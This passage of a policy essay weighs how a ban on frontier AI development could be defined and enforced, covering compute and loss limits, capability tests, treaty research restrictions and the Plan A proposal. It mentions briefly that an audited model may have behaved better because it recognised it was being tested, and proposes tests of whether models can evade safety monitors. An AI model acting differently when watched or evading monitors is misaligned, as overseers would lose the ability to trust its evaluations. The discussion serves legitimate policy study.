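If the TasteVal multiplier keeps doubling every three months, a two-month lead in models makes a leader's experiments about 1.6 times as efficient. If a small team uses open-weight models that trail the leader's internal ones by six months, the leader's experiments would be four times as efficient. Both advantages are small compared with the difference in computing power, which may be nearly 700-fold even for a team with 2,000 chips. So agents probably won't help small teams overtake leaders that keep working. Agents could narrow the gap for a team whose chips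 sit idle because it has too few people to plan experiments, but leaders have the chips to test far more of what their agents propose.

Agents might make computing power less important if each generation made the next one much better at choosing experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability that better research judgment alone could set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that gains on one chip carry over to frontier research, and that progress won't slow down once it requires new ideas.

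If the leaders stopped, however, a team with a hundredth of their computing power would need roughly four to ten years to reach the same point, on the estimates given earlier. If agents doubled the team's pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic's overall pace, it would need between two and five years. A small team might not get the full doubling, because Anthropic had far more computing power for its experiments. The team's agents would also be no better than those available when the leaders stopped, unless it could improve them itself.

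## How a ban could define work beyond the frontier

Developers and inspectors need a test for which projects a frontier-only ban forbids. Such a ban would need at least one of four tests found in recent proposals: how much computing the training takes, how well the base model predicts text, how capable the finished model is, and which company builds it. None of these proposals is itself a frontier-only ban. One is much stricter, and the others would slow the leaders down rather than stop them.

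### Training compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

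The treaty would forbid much work that is far behind the frontier. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴, so nobody could legally repeat either training run. Even Qwen3-8B, at 1.7 × 10²⁴, is over the limit. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think too high a limit would do enormous harm.

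A frontier-only ban could instead set the limit at the size of the largest training run so far, but that would permit too much. Grok 4 may have used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a limit at that level would have allowed every Claude model released in 2026 that used less than 10²⁶, including some that advanced the frontier. Existing laws have a similar problem. According to 机器之心, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models are subject to safety duties, and Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵.

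The main advantage of a compute limit is that it can be applied before a model exists. An inspector who knows how many chips a developer has and how long it plans to use them can calculate the size of a run before it starts. The limit on chips also makes large violations slow. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would pass 10²² FLOP in 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴.

### Pretraining loss

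A compute limit doesn't account for how well a developer uses its chips, whereas pretraining loss improves with better methods as well as more computing. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that AI developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they met an agreed milestone for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

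Pachocki also published the losses of OpenAI's own models. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times faster than before. OpenAI's unreleased November model was already at 0.732, and falling from there to 0.70 would take about two and a half months at the 2026 pace.

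Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit, first because it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so losses can be compared only within the same company.

| Model | Company | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
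|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher.

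Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make their loss look worse, for example by changing how they finish pretraining or by training partly for a goal other than predicting the next token. They would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't pay for a low loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary design choices.

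Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Anthropic audited four Claude models that had gone through the same training after pretraining. The misalignment score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which has the weakest base model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which has the strongest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests, so it may have behaved better because it knew it was being tested.

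Comparing companies is probably an easier problem to solve. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that a model's loss depends on its training text and how it divides text into tokens. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily build a shared test set. Ivanov has already done something similar in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He tested the base models of 19 open-weight reasoning models on the same nine datasets, correcting for differences in how they divide text into tokens.

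Ivanov used those measurements to estimate how much a loss limit would slow progress. Among models whose base models had equal loss, capability scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the rate at which the best open models improved overall. If the same holds for the leaders, a loss limit would at most halve their speed. But the leaders might put far more effort into reinforcement learning if it were the only route left.

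Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a loss limit, and they see the stage of training it misses as a reason to add further limits. But they also think existing base models may be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

### Capability

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of the finished model: a general capability score, tests of whether the model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures for models the public cannot use.

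The capability score is the most natural test for a frontier-only ban, because the ban is about capability, but regulators would have to choose a number. On Anthropic's index, the company's strongest internal model is almost seven points ahead of Fable 5.2, its best public one, and about ten ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, though the test settings favoured the Claude models. If regulators set the limit at the best public model, Anthropic has already crossed it, but if they set it at the best internal model, followers could legally go well beyond anything now on sale. Regulators would also need to know that the internal model existed and specify the test conditions, since a good scaffold can raise a score.

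Kaplan expects capability scores to be harder to manipulate than loss. To lower its score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie to its auditors. This argument is weaker for a model the company never plans to sell, and it hardly applies to a small team with no customers.

The larger weakness is that a developer gets the final score only after it has trained the model, and by then somebody could misuse or steal it. Evaluators could test unfinished versions during training, but only if they had access to the project. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that a company wait a set number of days after finishing a frontier model before using it for AI research, which would give evaluators time to test it.

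### Companies

A rule can also name the developers it covers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out three steps:

1. Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

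Amodei says pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, and outlines a possible law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

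Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to check how fast such companies are moving. Each company would log what every chip does and who is using it, then sort the work into categories such as serving customers, safety research and capabilities research. It would publish the totals about every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In their example, a company that uses 66% of its computing to improve capabilities would cut this to 20%, and the share that serves customers would rise from 19% to 51%. With strong auditing, they think the error could stay at about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

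Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's allocation, so at least one leading lab already keeps such records.

The scheme depends on what counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to count too much rather than too little. But they treat work that uses very little computing as negligible, however they classify it. That is sensible if the aim is to limit how a company uses its chips, but risky if the next important method comes from a small experiment.

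Dean and Larsen devote an appendix to limiting the scheme to frontier companies. This limit would require a definition of a frontier company, which raises the earlier problems again. If the definition depends on having a frontier model, the rule would cover a small team only after it had built one. A definition based on having many chips would never cover a team that needed few.

### Two test cases

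Two projects show how differently these rules would treat small teams. In the first, a team downloads an open base model and trains it with reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did to make R1-Zero. In the second, a team invents a pretraining method with a compute-equivalent gain of 3. The table shows when regulators or evaluators would learn of each project if everyone followed the rules.

| Type of rule | Reinforcement learning on an open base model | Method that trebles efficiency |
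|---|---|---|
| Treaty's compute limits | Before training, if it needs over 16 H100s or 10²² FLOP | When the team plans to use it in a run that large |
| Loss limit | Never | When a base model approaches the limit |
| Capability limit | When tests show that the finished model exceeds the limit | When tests show that a model built with it exceeds the limit |
| Frontier companies only | Never, unless a covered company does it | Never, unless a covered company adopts it |

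### Reinforcement learning on an open base model

How the treaty's thresholds apply depends largely on whether the compute count includes the base model's pretraining. If it covers only the new run, DeepScaleR would have needed no approval for its compute. Its 3,800 chip-hours come to less than 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, even assuming its A100 chips were as fast as H100s. DeepCoder, with 32 H100s for two and a half weeks, would have reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. It would have needed approval, and its chips would have had to be in a monitored facility. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took up to 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which the treaty would also allow with monitoring.

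If the count includes pretraining, R1-Zero would be illegal, because V3-Base's pretraining alone exceeded the limit. Any further training of Qwen3-8B would also be illegal, even a $30 run that a frontier-only ban would not need to forbid. But if the count excludes pretraining, it leaves out most of the work that made the finished model capable.

A loss limit would not apply to this project under either count, because the team does no pretraining. This exemption matters most if the leaders stop. The best open-weight models have trailed the best public closed ones by about 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At Ivanov's rate of 6.9 points a year, open models would close that gap in about 14 months without any improvement in their base models' loss. A small team would probably take longer, because large companies made most of the models in this trend and could learn from the leaders while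 making them.

A capability limit fits this case best. The team could still reproduce R1, and the limit would apply only if the result passed the frontier, which none of the reproductions came near. But someone would have to test the model, and Amodei's evaluators would be inside frontier companies. Outsiders might not test a small team's model until after the team had released its weights, when nobody could recall them.

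Rules for frontier companies would leave the team alone whatever it built, so they could miss the very developer that had broken through.

### A method that trebles efficiency

The treaty's thresholds would not stop a team from inventing such a method with 16 chips and runs below 10²² FLOP. Half of the inventions in Barnett's catalogue took less than a tenth of that compute. Inspectors could first notice the method when the team applied for a larger run, because the treaty would allow only approved methods in monitored training. They would therefore learn of it before anyone used it in a large model.

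The treaty's limits would then be less strict than they appear. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce what used to take 3 × 10²⁴, close to V3-Base's pretraining. Scher and colleagues expect about one such threefold improvement a year if research continues. To keep unmonitored chips equally harmless, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. The treaty lets its members change the thresholds, but Scher and colleagues don't want governments to have to monitor home computers, so they would also restrict the research.

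A loss limit works better when methods improve. A leader that adopted the new method would reach the limit with a third of the compute and would have to stop there, with no change to the rule. The small team would still be far from the limit. If the part of its loss above the floor falls as C⁻⁰·⁰⁵, where C is compute, a threefold gain in efficiency lowers that part by about 5%, while a leader with a hundred times as much compute would be about 21% lower. Because loss falls fairly predictably as compute grows, a developer could often forecast before starting a run that it would cross the limit.

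But the method would remain available after the leader stopped. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that companies would use a pause on pretraining to look for better training methods. Larsen and colleagues warn that such unused methods could leak to other developers, or let a company catch up very quickly if it broke the rule or the limit ended. They would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well as large pretraining runs.

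A capability limit would not cover a method for building models beyond the frontier until someone used it to build one, so researchers could develop several such methods before any test gave a warning.

Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, the inventors would be outside the covered companies, but their method could weaken the limits on those companies. Cutting capabilities work from 66% to 20% of a company's computing would leave that work with about a third as much computing as before. A method that makes each training run three times as efficient would nearly offset the cut for training runs, though not for the company's other experiments. The improvement would not be visible in the published percentages.

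The small team might invent the method on a covered company's chips. If it rented the company's AI agents for the research, that computing would be logged as serving customers, the category that grows from 19% to 51% in Dean and Larsen's example.

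## What such a ban must cover under each answer

A frontier-only ban has to cover far more people if small teams can advance the frontier than if they can only reproduce it. In a mixed case, small teams invent better methods, but only large clusters can turn them into frontier models.

### If small teams only follow

Suppose every leader stops today and the followers carry on. With constant budgets, a follower reaches the frozen level after T years, where

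T = ln R / ln g

This is the earlier delay formula, in which R is the leader's computing advantage and g the yearly improvement in training efficiency. Here, though, the leaders have not advanced in the meantime, so the follower catches up with them.

| Leader's computing compared with the follower's | g = 1.57 | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.1 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 7 months |
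| 100 times | 10.2 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 times | 15.3 years | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The rate of 1.57 comes from Patel and Han's small experiments, and the rate of 60 from a period when followers had leaders to copy. After a freeze, followers would probably start near their present rate while they worked through the papers and models that leaders had already released, and then slow down. If they can only follow, they would run out of new methods, and g would fall towards 1. At g = 1, ln g is zero, so better efficiency alone would never close the gap.

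*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives another reason to expect g to fall. It models how the length of the tasks that AI can complete depends on computing and algorithms. In the model, investment in computing also drives progress in algorithms, so developers who stopped buying chips would find fewer new methods too. However, the model relies on data from 2019 to 2025, when computing and task length both grew steadily, which makes it hard to separate the effects of computing and algorithms.

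Even without new methods, followers would close a hundredfold gap in operations in about 14 years, because chip improvements let a constant budget buy about 1.4 times as many operations each year as the year before. A follower could also raise money and buy a hundred times as many chips, though it would no longer be a small team.

In this case nobody gets past the frozen level, but many more groups reach it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 developers can afford a training run as large as the leaders' last one, 100 can afford a tenth of it, and 1,000 can afford a hundredth. At g = 3, the number of groups that can reach the frozen level grows tenfold every 2.1 years, so it rises from 10 to 1,000 in a little over four years.

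How much this matters depends on what the frozen models can do. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could directly cause a catastrophe or substantially help to build a model that would, or if someone could modify it to do either. If the frozen models are well short of that, governments might tolerate a thousand groups having them. If not, a ban on going further comes too late. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model. Regulators would then have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which Barnett considers much harder.

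The ban would also have to bind more developers than today's leaders. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They expect the next closest developer to catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere. Those followers are large companies or countries, and nothing in this case prevents them from going further once they catch up. A ban that named only today's frontier companies would therefore need to add new ones before they passed the current frontier.

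### Leaks, releases and access to outputs

The times in the table apply to followers who train their own models. A follower who obtains a leader's weights does not have to wait. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If followers cannot invent, how fast the frozen level spreads depends largely on what leaders release or leak.

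A frontier-only ban, taken literally, would let a leading developer publish the weights of its best model, because publishing them does not advance the frontier. One release could give thousands of groups a capability they would otherwise have needed years to reach. To limit how many groups are at the frontier, a government would therefore have to restrict releases as well as training.

The ban would also have to require strong security. If an unreleased model leaked, followers could immediately have a model better than the best public one, and deleting the original would not undo the leak. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem, since ordinary training saves many copies of a model on many chips. Even a company that had deleted a model might be unable to prove it to a rival government.

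Leaked methods would keep g above 1 after the public supply of new methods had run out, though they would not give a follower a finished model.

It is harder to judge whether the ban must cover access to outputs. If the leaders kept selling their frozen models, followers could keep distilling them. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) lists open problems for its monitoring proposal. These include finding better limits on how much capability a follower can gain from distillation, and whether anyone could tell early on that a company's defences against weight theft were good enough.

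Closing off access altogether would take existing models away from ordinary customers, which Barnett's scheme deliberately avoids to make restraint less burdensome. It might also be unnecessary if the government could accept many groups reaching the frozen model's level. The student models described earlier rarely passed a much larger teacher in general ability, so distillation from a frozen model would mostly help followers reach its level sooner.

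### If small teams can lead

If small teams can pass the frontier, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, or restrict the research that makes small clusters powerful.

Governments would soon be unable to shrink the permitted clusters any further. At threefold progress a year, the treaty's allowance of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to fall below one chip within three years. This would take about 19 months at sixfold progress and about eight months at 60-fold, the highest estimate Barnett cites. After that, governments would have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would be wrong even if it were possible.

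These figures also assume that progress is smooth. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress if the need falls threefold a year. If a small team came up with another invention like that, regulators might have no time to lower the limit. A method outside deep learning could need far less computing from the start, and Byrnes expects this of a method that learns like the brain.

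### The treaty's limits on research

For these reasons, Article VIII of the proposed treaty would restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that make it significantly more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods that would let developers train dangerous models outside monitored facilities or avoid the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

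An international office would classify each restricted project as controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and prevent banned research. The ban would also cover funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing the work. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, would stay legal.

The scope of this ban is unclear. The treaty refers to methods that "significantly increase" capabilities, and Scher and colleagues hope to keep the restrictions narrow. Yet they write in their commentary that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, including research on the later stages of training and on running finished models.

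The broad reading would forbid much of the work that a frontier-only ban is supposed to permit. Teams at ByteDance and Ant Group, for example, had to change DeepSeek's algorithm to match its results. Under the broad reading, a team could legally rebuild R1 but might need permission to fix the algorithm if the rebuild failed. An exemption for work on known capabilities would help, but a fix it allowed might also improve a frontier model.

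### Checking that nobody does banned research

Article IX would have each country set up an agency that stays in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, explains the rules to them and penalises violations. The agency would also provide a secure way to report banned discoveries made by accident.

As an international check, the treaty would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or now work close to them. The researcher's home country could supervise the interviews. Officials would also track where these researchers work and place auditors inside some high-risk organisations. Article X of the treaty would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum.

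If the treaty's council called for an inspection of a suspicious site, the country concerned would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the council would decide by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The treaty partly makes up for this by letting both countries verify compliance independently with their own intelligence agencies.

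Scher and colleagues think this could work because few people do frontier research. They counted 2,708 people credited on papers and announcements for six leading models, and raised the total to about 5,000 to allow for companies that don't publish lists of contributors. The group critical to frontier development is probably in the hundreds. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

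The size of the task depends heavily on which of these groups the agencies need to follow. If each person has two interviews a year and an interviewer can conduct 200 a year, one interviewer can cover 100 people.

| Group | People | Interviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at top AI companies | 5,000 | 50 |
| People who attend top conferences | 70,000 | 700 |
| People with basic technical knowledge | 10 million | 100,000 |

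If small teams can lead, the 5,000 researchers at top companies are the wrong group to watch. Seven people developed Muon in public contests, and one person wrote the paper on the Tiny Recursive Model. Neither project moved the frontier, but the next important idea could come from people who are just as hard to identify in advance. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large research efforts, but they admit that a project on a different kind of AI might involve only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. The checks are therefore weakest against small teams, which governments would most need to detect in this case.

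Barnett warns that limits on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. The agents tested so far are much better at tuning known methods than at inventing new ones, so this has not happened yet. But even an agent that is only good at tuning could help a small team improve its efficiency.

A law could still be useful without catching everyone. Most researchers want legal jobs, funding and publications, so Scher and colleagues suggest starting with restrictions on publishing and funding. These would probably slow the field a great deal, but a small team could still make the one discovery that mattered.

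### Costs to science and free speech

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". The exemption for applications would not fully protect other scientific fields, because they rely on general methods. FlashAttention, for example, can speed up Transformers used to study proteins as well as those used to write software. The ban on more efficient chips would also keep other heavy computing more expensive than it needed to be.

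Limits on teaching and publishing also raise free speech problems. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person does not work for the government. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine violates the First Amendment.

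The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets the US government stop inventors from disclosing or even using inventions that affect national security, and the government has issued hundreds of secrecy orders for cryptography. It also used arms export rules to limit the spread of cryptography until 1996. Biologists accepted voluntary limits after the 1975 Asilomar conference, including a halt to certain especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

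Governments and scientists have restricted research before, but these precedents don't show that restrictions would work as well for AI. A person who learns how to build a nuclear weapon still needs fissile material, whereas many people who read about a better training method already have chips to try it on. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of AI methods is already widespread in the private sector, which makes a ban more difficult.

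They also acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse powers to track researchers and monitor computers. They argue that racing to superintelligence would be worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They propose narrow powers, transparency and joint international control as safeguards.

This answer depends on how likely superintelligence is. A reader who thinks it could arrive within a few years may accept serious limits on research. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who finds the whole scenario implausible, and agrees that people who do not expect superintelligence soon should oppose such measures. In their view, the restrictions would be a burden imposed to prevent a danger that does not exist.

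### Losses that governments cannot reverse

Barnett argues for acting early because some mistakes are permanent. *The Closing Window* lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and assesses how easily they could undo each one.

| Reversibility | Ways of losing control |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI and more computing at the time of use; developing a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can operate by itself |
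| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training across scattered sites; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Ways around chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

These are Barnett's judgments rather than measurements, but the reasoning behind them is mostly sound. Inspectors can improve their monitoring equipment and a government can change its mind about inspections, whereas nobody can make researchers around the world forget a better algorithm or delete every copy of a popular model.

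If small teams can only reproduce frontier AI, the permanent mistake is to create or release a dangerous model. If they can advance it, publishing a very efficient method may be just as permanent. Barnett expects that governments will need at least some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

Barnett also argues that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so governments should act before they can measure it. This is a good reason to take precautions that do little harm, such as tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places and letting small users rent computing from large data centres instead of buying it. It is a weaker reason to ban research now, because a ban would harm science immediately, while the point of no return could be many years away.

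### If small teams invent but need large clusters

In the mixed case, a small team can discover a method that improves frontier models but cannot train such a model itself. Controlling large clusters would then stop anyone from training a model beyond the frontier, without rules on what researchers may study. This would work only until better methods made it possible to train a frontier model on clusters that nobody monitors.

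At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, so matching a 10²⁶ FLOP run in that time would require methods about 500 times as efficient as today's. Two thousand H100s perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year and would require methods about four times as efficient.

| Unmonitored chips | g = 1.57 | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 years | 5.6 years | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |
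| 2,000 | 3.1 years | 15 months | 9 months | 4 months |

How long a rule would last therefore depends heavily on the size of cluster it leaves unmonitored. A rule that exempted everyone with fewer than a few thousand chips might last only a year or two. A limit of 16 chips would last longer, but it would cover many universities and small companies. The table's times are for matching today's frontier rather than passing it, and they would all be longer if they included the computing needed for experiments.

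Improvements that help mainly at large scale might make the control last even longer. In AI Futures Project's online discussion of *Plan A*, one participant argued that small laboratories were unlikely to find a low-compute route to superintelligence because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated a similar figure, 88%.

But "scale" in that calculation meant a training run of about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its budget for 2023. Sixteen H100s can do 15 times as much computing in a year, enough to get nearly all the benefit of the Transformer and of the corrected rule for dividing computing between parameters and data. Future methods may start to help only at much larger scales, but the past record doesn't guarantee that they will.

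Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) accepts that control of computing is temporary. Once people can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, rival countries can no longer check each other, because either could have a few such machines somewhere. The essay predicts that this will take a few decades at most. It says cheap measures could delay this, but preventing it entirely might require authoritarian-seeming measures or a general slowdown in economic progress.

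Barnett's few months and these few decades differ partly because Barnett's warning concerns a world in which researchers remain free to improve AI algorithms, while *Plan A* would deliberately slow that improvement. So even in the mixed case, controlling computing for a decade or more probably requires some control over methods.

### Plan A's bet on computing

AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, presents a recommendation as a scenario. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which they delay until 2040. They monitor nearly all AI chips, raise the permitted level of capability slowly, and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Their agreement therefore differs from a frontier-only ban, but both have to keep small or secret projects from passing the permitted level.

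The plan would make nearly all AI research public, including code, experiments and algorithms, while keeping model weights secure. This openness would help secret projects, so most further progress would come from more computing power, which can't be copied from a published paper. The plan would also favour algorithmic improvements that don't spread easily, such as very large collections of training tasks, methods that work only at large scale, and software designed closely around particular chips.

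The paper argues that a secret project would progress slowly because it would have far less computing power than the rest of the world. It assumes the project would have the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. Roughly half of those would be used for AI research, about 200 times what the project would have. Larsen estimates that with a tenth of the computing power, runaway progress by AI researchers would take about six times as long, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. If that relationship held over a 200-fold difference, the secret project would be about 60 times slower than the rest of the world working at full speed, or 18 to 120 times slower using the ends of the interval.

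This comparison can understate the project's capacity. At the speed assumed earlier, 500,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in six days. Scher and colleagues argue more generally that danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. The share would matter most if superintelligence required far more computing than today's frontier models, but 500,000 chips would be ample if a dangerous model needed only a little more.

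A project of that size would need a government's backing. A small team would have at most a few thousand chips, so the plan's reliance on limiting computing power should work much better against it, unless someone published a method that needed very little computing.

### Whether to publish better methods

Cotra (2026) argues in *Total research transparency would be nice* that publication would make rules much easier to write and enforce. Cotra works at METR, which recently questioned AI companies about the risk of losing control of their models. METR had to justify each question in advance, company lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. This left little room to find problems that nobody had thought to ask about.

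If outsiders could see all the research, they could work out which practices were dangerous and check directly whether companies had stopped using them. Rival companies' researchers would be especially good at spotting violations, since they have the expertise and a reason to report them. Cotra thinks regulators could then rely on fairly general principles instead of a precise rule for every case.

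Cotra does not expect governments to adopt the idea in full, because companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. A more limited system of outside auditors is more likely, though it would then be harder to know whether AI systems deserve trust.

The benefits Cotra describes come mainly from seeing what large developers do, but anyone else could use the same information dangerously. A critic in AI Futures Project's discussion expects open research to eventually produce a method efficient enough to create superhuman AI on modest hardware, and cites Byrnes in support. The critic would restrict the publishing and teaching of advanced methods, require security clearances for researchers, and place American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Ideally, the critic would dissolve the AI companies and ban the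 research completely.

A defender of the plan said this criticism was overstated because *Plan A* would do a lot to slow algorithmic progress. If every discovery became public immediately, companies couldn't profit by keeping discoveries secret and would have less reason to look for them. The critic replied that secrecy had never driven the field. Google published the Transformer freely, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it.

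The critic is right about the history, but the two arguments concern different researchers. Losing trade secrets would discourage companies that invest in research for profit, but it would do little to discourage academics and hobbyists, who already publish what they find. If small teams can advance the frontier, a regulator would most need to slow down these academics and hobbyists.

One of the plan's authors replied that limits on what researchers may say to each other would probably damage public understanding of AI risks and of companies' safety arguments. The author was open to stricter measures if governments were willing to take them and could reduce that damage. Another participant asked how secrecy would keep a deal stable once both governments knew an extremely efficient method, since each could use it without the other knowing. The critic conceded that the situation would almost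 certainly end in disaster even with secrecy. On this view, restricting publication is meant to delay the discovery.

The plan's very rough guess is that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under full publication, 47% if researchers worked in secure sites and published only edited reports, and 14% if they could not leave or communicate with the outside. If a group with 16 H100s had no ideas of its own, methods elsewhere improved threefold a year, and the same shares applied to the logarithm of that improvement, the group would reach today's frontier after about 8 years under full publication, 12 with secure sites and 40 with full isolation. Secure sites would add only about four years, so only extreme secrecy would delay such a group much, and it would have no effect on a small team that made its own discoveries.

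Under Plan A, companies may study new algorithms but must publish them, and regulators then decide which are too dangerous to use. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that this would create a stock of forbidden methods, all of which any country or company could apply almost at once if the deal collapsed. They would also have far more computing power by then, because the plan lets the world's supply grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make runaway progress about five times as fast, so progress after a collapse in 2040 could be roughly 600 times faster than after one at the start.

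Small teams would have access to the published methods but not to the computing. They could also apply new reinforcement learning methods to existing open-weight models without pretraining anything. Larsen and colleagues think existing base models may be good enough for such training to produce a superhuman researcher. If so, the plan's limits on large training runs would not prevent it.

Forethought would reverse the plan's priorities by having governments stop the growth of computing and let capabilities rise slowly through better software, favouring methods that work only on large clusters. This would leave less unused computing for anyone who broke the deal, but it would also produce more software advances that could leak. To counter leaks, Forethought suggests better security and software that runs badly on the hardware of secret projects. It leans towards this approach partly because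 governments could add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy valuable ones. Larsen agrees that limits on computing might be easier to enforce than limits on algorithms.

People who favour openness and people who favour a halt both like parts of *Plan A*. According to thezvi, Boaz Barak of OpenAI welcomes its emphasis on sharing information widely. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a complete shutdown is more likely to work, and doubts that people working with AI would find the right way to make superintelligence safe. AI Futures Project lists a shutdown as an alternative and says it might be better than its own recommendation.

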